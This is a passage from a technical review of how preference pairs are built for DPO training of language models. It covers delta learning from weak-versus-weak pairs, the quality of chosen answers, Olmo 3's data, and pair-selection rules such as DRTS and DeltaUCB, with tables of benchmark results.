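The size rule must sometimes be wrong, since a 1.5B model will occasionally write the better answer. To see whether these errors matter, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the answers from Qwen 3B and 1.5B. Its labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, and the one trained on the size rule's labels averaged 63.4.

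This is direct evidence that an annotator can be unnecessary. If GPT-4o was right in every disagreement, nearly a fifth of the size rule's labels were wrong. By the $2p-1$ formula, random errors at that rate would reduce the push towards the better answer to 61% of its strength with perfect labels, yet the average didn't fall. Many of the disputed pairs were probably near-ties, where a wrong label does little harm.

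The two students had similar average scores, but the choice of annotator still affected their results on individual benchmarks and the length of their answers. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels scored higher than the other on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions (62.4 against 57.7), and lower on MATH (40.6 against 42.6). Its answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts were also about 200 characters longer. Geng and colleagues think this explains its lower score on that benchmark, which corrects for length.

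The test also used pairs in which one generator was clearly better. The size rule gives no useful label when both answers come from the same model or from two equally capable models, and a good annotator is hardest to replace on those pairs.

### How two wrong teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove that a student can learn from two teachers that are both worse than it is, but their proof is for a linear classifier with yes-or-no outputs, which is much simpler than a language model.

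Such a classifier is defined by a direction in space. It labels every input on the side the direction points to as yes and the rest as no. One direction, the truth, gives every input the correct label. The inputs are spread evenly in all directions, so a classifier's error rate is the angle between its direction and the truth, divided by 180°. A student 36° from the truth mislabels 20% of inputs.

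Two teachers label every input, and training pushes the student towards the better teacher's label and away from the worse teacher's. When the teachers give the same label, the two pushes cancel and the student doesn't change. Over many inputs, the student moves along the difference between the two teachers' directions, after each is scaled to length 1.

In two dimensions, we can let the truth point east. Any error is then a deviation to the north or the south. Suppose the student is 80% accurate and points 36° north of east. The teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, which puts them 54° and 72° away from east, each on either side. The better teacher's direction reaches 0.588 to the east and the worse one's 0.309, so their difference always points 0.279 to the east, towards the truth. The part that points north or south depends on which errors the teachers make. Adding a fifth of the difference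 to the student's direction gives these results:

| Better teacher | Worse teacher | Sideways part of the difference | Student's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54° north | 72° north | 0.142 south | 81.7% |
| 54° south | 72° north | 1.760 south | 91.5% |
| 54° south | 72° south | 0.142 north | 80.3% |
| 54° north | 72° south | 1.760 north | 73.7% |

The student improves in three of the four cases, even though both teachers are less accurate than the student. When the teachers err in the same direction, subtracting one teacher's signal from the other's removes most of the error they share. In the last case the student gets worse, because the better teacher makes the same kind of error as the student and the worse teacher makes the opposite kind, so training amplifies the student's error.

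The theorem's main condition separates the good cases from the bad one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the truth and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. A small step helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle s_\perp, v_\perp \rangle$$

where $s_\perp$ is the sideways part of the student's direction and $v_\perp$ the sideways part of the difference between the teachers. The inner product $\langle s_\perp, v_\perp \rangle$ is positive when the two point the same way. The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. In the example it is 0.096 in every row, while the right side is −0.068, −0.837, 0.068 and 0.837.

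The bad case is more common in two dimensions than in larger spaces because errors can only point north or south, so they often line up. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen errors are almost perpendicular, so the right side is close to zero. For a student and teachers with these accuracies, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

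Training also has to stop before the student moves too far. In the second row of the table, adding the whole difference instead of a fifth of it would move the student past the truth and leave it only 73.8% accurate.

The proof shows that the mechanism is possible, but it describes language models only loosely. It uses a simpler loss than DPO, without the logistic function or the starting policy, and it doesn't predict that gains level off as the gap widens. Its most doubtful assumption is that errors are random, because language models learn from overlapping text and often share mistakes. A mistake that both generators make equally often cancels out, but training could reinforce a mistake that the larger generator makes more often than the smaller one, as in the last row.

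### Which gap teaches reasoning

All of these experiments set the gap by choosing the generators. The gap can still vary widely between pairs from the same generators, because the larger model may solve one problem well and fail the next. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore studied the generator-level gap and the sample-level gap separately in *Decomposing the Delta*. Their student model, Nemotron-8B, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they used 16,500 mathematics problems as training prompts.

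A first experiment confirmed that pairs from weak models work for reasoning. Training the student to prefer s1-7B's solutions over s1-3B's, without checking whether they were correct, improved it about as much as training it to prefer correct over incorrect solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. Training the student to imitate s1-7B made it worse.

The next experiment widened the generator-level gap by taking every rejected solution from s1-3B and the chosen ones from increasingly capable models. GPT-OSS 120B graded the solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before) and signal-to-noise (how little of the text is padding).

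| Generator of chosen solutions | Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | Gap in step coherence | Gap in signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 18.5 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| s1-14B | 34.8 | 1.60 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron-4B | 56.5 | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-8B | 61.0 | 2.01 | 1.18 |
| s1-32B | 55.0 | 2.00 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron-49B | 60.4 | 2.08 | 1.34 |

The student's mathematics scores hardly depended on the gap, perhaps because it was already strong at mathematics. Its scores on science questions and programming, which the training data didn't cover, rose as the gap widened. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the wider differences in reasoning quality. But the model generating the rejected solutions was fixed, so the chosen solutions also got better as the gap widened, and their quality could explain the result equally well.

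The sample-level tests used four datasets built from the same 3,500 problems, with all solutions generated by Nemotron-4B. One dataset labelled a correct solution as preferred over an incorrect one, one reversed those labels, one paired two correct solutions, and one paired two incorrect solutions. Surprisingly, all four datasets, even the one with reversed labels, raised the student's mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct over incorrect solutions gave the best result.

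Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. They may be right, but the gain from reversed labels could also mean that some of the improvement comes from any preference training on such solutions, however the pairs are labeled. In the bold-heading experiment, reversed pairs made the student worse, and pairs without a gap had no effect. Training on randomly labeled pairs would have provided the same kind of check on Lee and colleagues' result.

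To see which qualities matter, they took the pairs from s1-32B and s1-3B and selected those with the largest gap in each quality separately. The best 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2 points on the easier mathematics problems and 2.3 on the harder ones. With 5,000 pairs, the student came within 0.65 points of the 60% it reached on hard problems with all 16,500. This could save a developer a lot of training, but it is unclear how much the selection helped because the comparison doesn't include 5,000 pairs picked at random. Selecting by step coherence gave the most consistent results, but its effect is hard to isolate because 87% of its top 1,000 pairs were also among the top 1,000 for strategy coherence (whether the overall plan makes sense).

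On this evidence, a wide generator-level gap helps reasoning carry over to new subjects, and the sample-level gap is useful mainly for deciding which pairs to keep. Final-answer correctness seems to be a poor measure of the sample-level gap.

### The case for better chosen answers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion using the same student model, Tülu 3 8B before preference training. They find that the quality of the chosen answer matters most and that the quality gap has only a modest effect. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) made a similar argument for discarding pairs with poor chosen answers during training.

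Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a reward model and sorted them into five tiers, from best to worst. They then varied one answer in the preference pair at a time. The table shows the student's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was 12.7% before training. Scores are on the reward model's scale, on which most answers score below zero.

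| Chosen tier | Rejected tier | Mean score of chosen answers | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8 |

Replacing the worst rejected answers with good ones lowered the student's score by only 2.9 points when the chosen answers were the best ones. Using lower-quality chosen answers while keeping the worst answers as rejected lowered it by up to 10.7 points. The second and last rows have almost the same quality gap, but the student trained on better chosen answers scored 8.7 points higher.

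In a further test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers the same and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the quality gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the student's score by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 in another set raised it by 0.8. When they kept the gap roughly constant and improved the chosen answers, the student's score rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. These figures are averages of three runs, and the effect of the quality of the chosen answers is too large to be noise.

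They also offer a theoretical reason. If the chosen answers follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected answers a distribution $\pi_l$, drawn independently, the student that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is again the starting policy. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the starting policy, $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_0$ and only $\pi_w$ is left. The student then reproduces the chosen answers and can't surpass them.

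In other cases, the student can do better than both sets of answers under the same formula. Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and the student writes good ones 70% of the time. The chosen answers are good 60% of the time and the rejected ones 40%. With $\beta = 1$, good answers get a weight of $0.7 \times 0.6/0.4 = 1.05$ and bad ones $0.3 \times 0.4/0.6 = 0.2$, so the trained student writes good answers 84% of the time. This effect is delta learning, and it follows from Pan and colleagues' result. A smaller $\beta$ makes it stronger. At 0.1, the value they used, the formula gives more than 99%, although real training stops long before that point.

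### Whether the two findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from how good the chosen answers were compared with the student's own. Geng and colleagues were mainly interested in chosen answers that were no better than the student's, so training the student to imitate them can't improve it. Pan and colleagues also trained the student to imitate their best tier of answers, and this alone raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 35.8. Those answers were clearly better than the student's, so they fail the first condition of the delta learning hypothesis. When the chosen answers are that good, we would expect their quality to matter most.

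The two groups' findings also agree more than their main results suggest. Geng and colleagues found that widening the gap stops helping beyond a certain point, and most of the gaps Pan and colleagues tested may have been past that point. Even training on pairs with a low-tier answer chosen over the worst one doubled the student's AlpacaEval 2 score. Both groups also found that very weak chosen answers limit the gain. But they measured quality on different scales, so a reward-model gap of 1.34 can't be converted exactly to GPT-4o's five-point scale.

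In the Qwen experiment, chosen answers from models much stronger than the student brought little extra benefit, which conflicts with the steady gains Pan and colleagues saw up to the best tier. The choice of benchmark explains part of the conflict. Pan and colleagues' student gained 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 from the low tier to the best, but only about 1 point each on IFEval and GSM8K, and Geng and colleagues averaged over eleven benchmarks. The reward model that sorted the answers and the GPT-4 Turbo annotator behind AlpacaEval 2 may also score the same style highly, which would inflate the apparent value of the best tier.

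That can't be the full explanation, because Geng and colleagues' student scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2 with chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, which itself scores only 17.8. Pan and colleagues got almost the same score, 36.5, from their best answers. The two experiments used different prompts, amounts of data and generation settings, so the match may be partly accidental. Geng and colleagues' result still shows that a high score on that benchmark doesn't require excellent chosen answers.

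Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that data from a single fixed pair of generators consistently did worse than data from many models, so pairing any larger model with any smaller one may not be enough.

A developer's choice depends on whether models stronger than the student are available. If they are, improving the quality of the chosen answers is worthwhile, at least up to the student's level and possibly beyond, as long as the rejected answers are clearly worse. If the student is the strongest model available, there are no better answers to learn from, so a reliable gap between weaker answers is the more promising source of improvement.

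## Rules for choosing which two answers to label

A developer who wants a reliable gap between two answers can build it into the rule that picks the pairs. While making Olmo 3, a family of open models it described in December 2025, the Allen Institute for AI tried a newer annotator, which didn't help, and then learned how much such a rule matters.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started from the preference data of the previous model, OLMo 2, which was built with the UltraFeedback method. They replaced the annotator GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and updated the pool of generators. Their first attempts didn't improve the student and even hurt it. They suspected that most of the new generators were so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed.

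They then changed the pairs by always including some answers from weak models in each prompt's set and using the answer with the lowest grade as the rejected one. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter student did on nine benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Preference data | Average of 9 | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 47.7 | 23.8 |
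| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 55.6 | 35.2 |
| GPT-4.1 and new generators | 55.4 | 51.2 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| Size rule only | 57.6 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| Size rule and annotated pairs together | 60.4 | 66.9 | 49.8 |

The third row doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 was a better annotator, because the generators changed too. GPT-4.1 may have labelled more accurately while the stronger generators cancelled the benefit. In the next two rows the annotator stays the same, so the extra 2.0 points come from the choice of pairs.

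The size rule, with Qwen3 32B as the larger model and Qwen3 0.6B as the smaller one, did as well as the best annotated data. Combining both kinds of pairs did better than using either alone, and Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two complement each other. But most of the gain over the size rule alone comes from BIG-Bench Hard, which rose by 17.4 points, while the other eight benchmarks rose by 1.0 point on average.

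### What went into the Olmo 3 data

The Olmo 3 Instruct models, which answer directly, therefore learn from both annotated pairs and size-rule pairs. Only the reasoning models, Olmo 3 Think, use no annotator. Few open models have visible reasoning, so Ettinger and colleagues couldn't assemble a varied pool of generators. Instead, they paired reasoning from Qwen3 32B with that from Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts.

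In a test for the reasoning models, training a student to imitate the 32B model's answers lowered the student's average from 70.3 to 64.5, even though the 32B model averages 83.2. Training the student to prefer those answers to the 0.6B model's answers raised its average to 72.9.

In both kinds of pairs, the chosen answer tended to be longer, and students trained on such pairs become wordy. The chosen answer was longer by more than 538 tokens (short pieces of text, often single words) in a fifth of the annotated pairs, and by more than 564 in a fifth of the size-rule pairs. For chat prompts and conversations with several turns, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

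This filter lowered the student's scores on mathematics benchmarks, where long answers help, but the developers nearly always preferred the shorter answers when they read them. The student that had started with shorter answers also performed better after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues think this is because that stage capped the 7B model's answers at about 8,000 tokens, and a concise model can do more within the limit.

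The final Instruct mix has 259,922 prompts. About 28% are for chat and precise instructions, 16% for code and 13% for science. The mix includes 10,000 multi-turn conversations in which the two answers differ only in the last turn. The developers had to find the proportions by trial, since adding more code prompts, for instance, made the student worse at code. They wrote nine candidate mixes by hand and kept the one that worked best.

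More pairs didn't always help either. With size-rule pairs, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition were still rising. The developers therefore treated the number of pairs as a setting to tune.

### Nine rules on one prompt

Olmo 3's changes were cumulative, so they don't show how well each rule works by itself. Melikidze and colleagues compared nine rules separately, using the same prompts, 30 generators, annotator (Qwen3 235B) and student (Tülu 3 8B before preference training) for each.

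Five of the rules use a predictor, which estimates how good each answer is before the annotator reads anything. The predictor is a 4-billion-parameter reward model that stays fixed, with 20 small networks on top that each score the answer. The average of the 20 scores is the prediction, and the more they disagree, the wider the range around it. The process runs on 64 prompts at a time. After each batch, the annotator's new labels train the small networks further, which improves the predictions.

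Suppose five generators have answered a prompt, with these invented scores:

| Answer | Predicted score | Range | Grade the annotator would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 4.8 |
| B (Qwen3 32B) | 1.8 | 1.5 to 2.1 | 4.9 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 4.2 |
| D (Qwen3 0.6B) | −0.5 | −1.7 to 0.7 | 2.6 |
| E | −1.0 | −1.4 to −0.6 | 2.0 |

Nobody knows the grades in the last column until the annotator has read the answers.

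The random rule draws any two of the five. There are ten possible pairs, with an average gap of 1.6 grade points.

With the best-against-worst rule, the annotator grades all five answers, and the rule pairs the highest-graded answer with the lowest-graded one. In this case, the label prefers B over E, with a gap of 2.9.

The UltraFeedback rule, as in the Tülu 3 recipe, pairs the best of four graded answers with a random one of the other three. If the four are A, B, C and D, then B is the best, and the gap is 0.1, 0.7 or 2.3, depending on which answer it is paired with. The gap averages 1.6 over all possible draws, the same as for random pairs.

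The fixed pair is the size rule applied to one particular pair of models. B is chosen over D without anyone reading the answers, and the gap is 2.3.

Three rules come from research on dueling bandits, the problem of finding the best of several options by comparing two at a time. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".) The first, InfoMax, looks for the comparison with the least certain outcome. For each pair it computes the highest and the lowest probability of a win that the ranges allow, using the Bradley–Terry formula. For D against E, these are

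$$\sigma(0.7 + 1.4) = 0.89 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma(-1.7 + 0.6) = 0.25$$

No other pair has such a wide spread, so InfoMax selects D and E, two weak answers with a gap of 0.6.

Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) draws a random number from each answer's range and picks the answer with the highest number. It then repeats the draw until a different answer has the highest number. Only A and B can be picked here, because C's highest possible number is below A's lowest. DTS therefore pairs A with B, and the gap is 0.1.

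MaxMinLCB also selects this pair. It chooses the answer with the highest worst-case chance of beating its toughest rival, then pairs it with that rival. A has at worst a 43% chance of beating B, while B has at worst a 33% chance of beating A, so MaxMinLCB chooses A first and B as its opponent.

Melikidze and colleagues designed the last two rules themselves, to get wide gaps without grading every answer. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) makes one random draw and takes the highest answer, as DTS does, but makes a second draw and takes the lowest. In the example, it selects A and E 58% of the time, with a gap of 2.8. Otherwise, it selects some other pairing of A or B with D or E.

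DeltaUCB does not choose randomly. It pairs the answer that has the highest upper limit with the one that has the lowest lower limit, here A (2.2) and D (−1.7). E has a lower predicted score than D, but D could turn out to be worse. The actual gap between A and D is 2.2.

With any of the five predictor-based rules, the annotator still grades both answers and decides which is better. A bad prediction therefore leads to a narrow gap but not to a wrong label.

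### What each rule was worth

Melikidze and colleagues trained a student with DPO on each rule's pairs, and separately trained a reward model. Before training, the student averaged 50.6 across GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, and the reward model scored 29.0 on RewardBench 2. Gains are changes from these scores, in percentage points.

| Rule | Mean grade, chosen | Mean grade, rejected | Student's gain | Reward model's gain |
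|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.75 | 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best against worst | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Fixed pair | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Rules with an average gap above 1.5 grade points improved the student's score by at least 11 points, while those with a gap below 1 improved it by less than 5. Among the four rules with gaps above 1.5, a wider gap didn't help further. The fixed pair had the narrowest gap of the four and produced the best student, which fits the levelling-off that Geng and colleagues found.

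The UltraFeedback rule requires the annotator to read twice as many answers as random pairs do, but the quality gap between the two answers in a pair is no wider, because both improve by about the same amount. The student also did slightly worse than with random pairs.

Much of the difference between the groups comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the four wide-gap rules raised scores by 26 to 32 points and random pairs raised them by 8. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS had a smaller advantage, with an average gain of 8.3 points compared with 3.6 for random pairs. Pairing the best answer with the worst raised scores on those three by an average of 5.2 points but made the student worse at following precise instructions.

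DRTS and DeltaUCB also needed fewer pairs. Students trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs beat students trained on 60,000 pairs from the random, UltraFeedback or dueling-bandit rules.

### Why pairs of strong answers taught little

DTS and MaxMinLCB were designed to find the best answers, and they did. In a typical bandit problem, a real user has to put up with the poor option in any comparison that includes one, so a good algorithm soon compares only the top options with each other. Collecting preference data doesn't have this drawback, and a poor answer is useful as the rejected half of a pair.

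The gaps under these two rules averaged 0.27 and 0.18 on the five-point scale, too small for reliable labels or a useful contrast. Olmo 3's first attempt probably failed for the same reason.

A test with smaller pools supports this. Using DRTS each time, Melikidze and colleagues compared the full pool of 30 generators with parts of it:

| Generators | Student's gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 11.2 |
| The 15 largest | 1.7 |
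| The 15 smallest | 7.3 |
| The 5 largest and the 5 smallest | 9.0 |

Without the small models, even a rule designed to pick pairs with wide gaps had few to choose from. Removing the large models did less harm because the 15 smallest still differ a good deal from one another.

InfoMax failed in a different way, by repeatedly selecting small models. It favors answers whose grades are hard to predict, and small models sometimes answer well but often don't, whereas large recent models nearly always get high grades. Its chosen answers averaged 3.67, far below any other rule's, and the gap was narrow as well.

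### Why reward models need variety

The fixed pair produced the best student and by far the worst reward model. InfoMax produced one of the weakest students, but its reward model was slightly better than the one from random pairs.

DPO has to improve the student from its current state, while a reward model has to score answers of every quality from any model. If Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one, a reward model can succeed in training just by recognising which of the two wrote each answer, which doesn't help it score answers from other models.

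Melikidze and colleagues also blame the lack of variety, although they didn't vary it on its own. DRTS and best against worst have much wider gaps and gave good reward models, so the width of the gap isn't the cause. Reward models also took longer to learn, needing about 40,000 pairs from the better rules to match one trained on the whole original UltraFeedback dataset.

### How far the ranking can be trusted

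The main comparison's figures for DRTS and DeltaUCB are probably too high. Melikidze and colleagues reran both rules with five random seeds. The student's gain averaged 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, with a standard deviation of 0.6 for each. The reward model's gain averaged 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB. DeltaUCB's reward model gain of 33.9 in the main comparison is about five standard deviations above its five-seed average.

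Tuning may explain this. For each rule that uses the predictor, the researchers searched a grid of twelve combinations of the predictor's settings. They chose one combination by the student's results and another by the reward model's, so the two gains listed for DRTS and for DeltaUCB evidently come from different datasets. Random pairs use no predictor and had no such search. In the repeated runs, both rules still clearly beat random pairs for training a student, but only matched them for training a reward model.

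The ranking also changes with the prompts and the training method. The table shows the student's gain with two other sets of prompts and with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that also train directly on labelled pairs.

| Rule | Skywork prompts, DPO | Tülu 3 prompts, DPO | UltraFeedback prompts, IPO | UltraFeedback prompts, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.3 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.8 | 5.1 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
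| Best against worst | 10.8 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Fixed pair | 14.9 | 12.4 | 9.8 | 14.5 |
| DRTS | 10.1 | 10.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| DeltaUCB | 9.5 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 17.5 |

With DPO, the wide-gap rules won by a large margin on every set of prompts. Best against worst and the fixed pair also beat both new rules on the Skywork and Tülu 3 prompts. With SimPO, the advantage of a wide gap nearly disappeared. Random pairs did a little better than best against worst or the fixed pair, and the UltraFeedback rule tied with DRTS. Repeated SimPO runs vary by about 1.5 points, so the exact order is unreliable, but a lead of 6 to 9 points over random pairs should have been visible.

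The argument for wide gaps therefore applies mainly to DPO, and a developer who trains with another method can't assume that it holds. DRTS is the safest choice because it was never far behind the best rule with any method, except on prompts where the fixed pair did unusually well.

### Moderate gaps or wide ones

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends moderate gaps instead. Its experiments used the same student and DPO, but Llama 3.1 70B scored eight answers to each prompt from 0 to 9. Four answers came from the student and four from a pool of other models.

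The student trained on pairs whose answers differed by 2 or 3 grade points did best. Students trained on pairs with a gap of 1 averaged 1.3 points lower, and those trained on gaps of 4 or more averaged 5.4 points lower. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, training on gaps of 4 or more lowered the score by 11.8 points.

A difference in scales can't explain the conflict. He and colleagues' wide group starts at a gap of 44% of their scale, while the average DRTS pair has a gap of 70% of its scale. If gaps that large were generally harmful, DRTS and pairing the best answer with the worst should have failed.

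A more likely explanation is that wide gaps looked harmful because of the prompts they came with, since sorting pairs by gap also sorts prompts. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, every rule produced one pair for every prompt, so all students saw the same prompts. He and colleagues balanced the number of pairs in each group, but a prompt can enter the wide group only if some model answered it badly, and many such prompts may be unclear or unusual. Their results support this, because students trained on prompts where models' grades varied widely did worse than students trained on prompts where grades varied little.

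Their second finding is stronger. With the distribution of gaps held constant, pairs whose chosen answer was graded 8 or higher beat pairs whose chosen answer was graded 6 or lower by 9.4 points on average. This agrees with Pan and colleagues, who found that the quality of the chosen answer matters more than the size of the gap. It also fits the rules above, since the chosen answers had an average grade above 4.5 out of 5 under all four successful rules.

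He and colleagues then added their rules one at a time, always with 14,000 pairs:

| Rule added | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, with answers graded separately | 42.2 |
| Moderate gaps | 42.6 |
| High grades for the chosen answer | 44.0 |
| One answer from the student, one from another model | 44.6 |
| Prompts on which grades vary little | 45.7 |

Moderate gaps contributed the least, and the 0.45 points they added could be noise.

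Mixing in the student's own answers helped only when they appeared among both the chosen and the rejected answers. In a separate test on three benchmarks, training on these mixed pairs gave an average score of 29.4. The average fell to 23.4 when the student had written every chosen answer and other models every rejected one. With the roles reversed, it fell to 15.9, below the 16.9 that the student scored before any preference training. He and colleagues suggest that the student learns from such one-sided data to tell which model wrote an answer, and that in the reversed case the training also suppresses the student's own way of writing.

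### Wide gaps with few other differences

A bad answer often differs from a good one in many ways that have nothing to do with quality, such as length, layout or tone. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose measuring how much of the difference between two answers is useful. Their score for a pair is

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

where $r$ is the quality gap according to a reward model. The edit distance $e$ is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. The last term, $p$, is the difference between the log-probabilities that the starting policy gives the two answers.

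A pair with a gap of 0.03, an edit distance of 400 and a probability difference of 100 has a score of $0.0075/501$, or about 0.000015. A second pair has a smaller gap of 0.02, but its edit distance is only 150 and its probability difference is only 30. Its score is $0.005/181$, or about 0.000028, so it ranks higher. Olmo 3's length filter is based on a similar idea but measures only one irrelevant difference.

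Across many training sets, a higher average DCRM tended to go with a larger gain on AlpacaEval 2. The correlation was moderate, at 0.59, and not much higher than the 0.43 for the reward gap alone.

Huang and Goyal also used the score to select pairs. They sampled five answers to each prompt from one model and compared two ways of choosing a pair, either by taking the answers with the highest and lowest rewards or by taking the pair with the highest DCRM. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

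| Student and source of answers | Before training | Highest against lowest reward | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, its own answers | 14.2 | 22.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, answers from Mistral 7B | 14.2 | 19.4 | 21.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, its own answers | 12.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, answers from Mistral 7B | 12.6 | 15.5 | 17.4 |

The gain is about 2 points in three of the four cases. Leaving the reward gap out of the score and selecting only for similarity lowered the Llama 2 student's win rate from 22.4 to 14.8. Leaving out the edit distance raised the win rate from 22.4 to 24.0 but lowered the scores on two other benchmarks, so the exact formula is probably not important.

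One of their comparisons is relevant to whether a developer needs an annotator. For each prompt, they paired an answer from Gemma 2 9B with one from Mistral 7B, then labelled the pairs in two ways. In one dataset, a reward model chose the preferred answer in each pair. In the other, they always marked Gemma's answer as preferred because Gemma is the stronger model. The two sets of labels differed on roughly 30% of pairs.

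The Llama 3.2 student's win rate rose from 14.2 to 20.0 with the reward model's labels but fell to 10.3 with the fixed labels. The fixed labels left the student below its starting level in six of eight cases across both students and four measures.

Geng and colleagues did not need an annotator, but their two generators came from the same family. Gemma and Mistral come from different developers and write in different styles. Huang and Goyal found that the student picked up some of these differences, such as frequent use of emojis. An annotator that reads the answers is worth using when two generators are closer in quality than in style.

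### Before or after annotation

A developer can choose pairs before the annotator reads anything or discard pairs afterwards, and the two approaches take different amounts of work. The random, fixed-pair and predictor-based rules choose beforehand. AIR's moderate-gap rule requires grades for all eight answers first, and the best-against-worst rule requires grades for the whole pool. The DCRM rule is in between, since it needs only scores from a reward model, which take little compute, and the starting policy's probabilities.

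Another disadvantage of grading first is that the annotator is likely to have overrated the answer with the highest of the thirty grades and underrated the one with the lowest. The average gap of 3.3 under best against worst is therefore probably too high. DRTS has less of this problem because the annotator grades the two answers only after the predictor has picked them.

Filtering an existing dataset makes sense when somebody else has already paid for the labels. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran an independent reward model over five public preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data, it scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Some of the remaining pairs must be the reward model's mistakes, and others are near-ties.

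They combined the five datasets, kept pairs with good prompts and a clear preference in the right direction, and dropped redundant ones. The resulting dataset was 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data, but students trained on it did better on key benchmarks. Filtering by prompt quality alone or by the reward model alone wasn't enough. The mix also draws on new sources, including a code dataset, so filtering can't account for all of the improvement.

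Rules that work on a pool of 30 generators require compute for generating answers as well as annotating them. Melikidze and colleagues used about 600 GPU hours to generate all the answers to the roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, another 600 to grade them all with the annotator, and 32 for the predictor. They graded every answer in advance to compare the rules, so they did not save any of this compute themselves. The last column below scales their figures by the number of answers each rule needs, assuming every answer takes the same compute.

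| Rule | Answers generated per prompt | Answers annotated per prompt | Rough GPU hours for 60,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pair | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Random | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 4 | 160 |
| DRTS, DeltaUCB and the bandit rules | 30 | 2 | 670 |
| Best against worst | 30 | 30 | 1,200 |

DRTS has to generate all 30 answers before it can pick two, so it uses about eight times as much compute as random pairs on the same prompts. But it needs fewer prompts. With 10,000 prompts, it would take about 110 GPU hours, and the student would still be better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs. Using only the five largest and five smallest models would reduce compute further but lose about 2 points.

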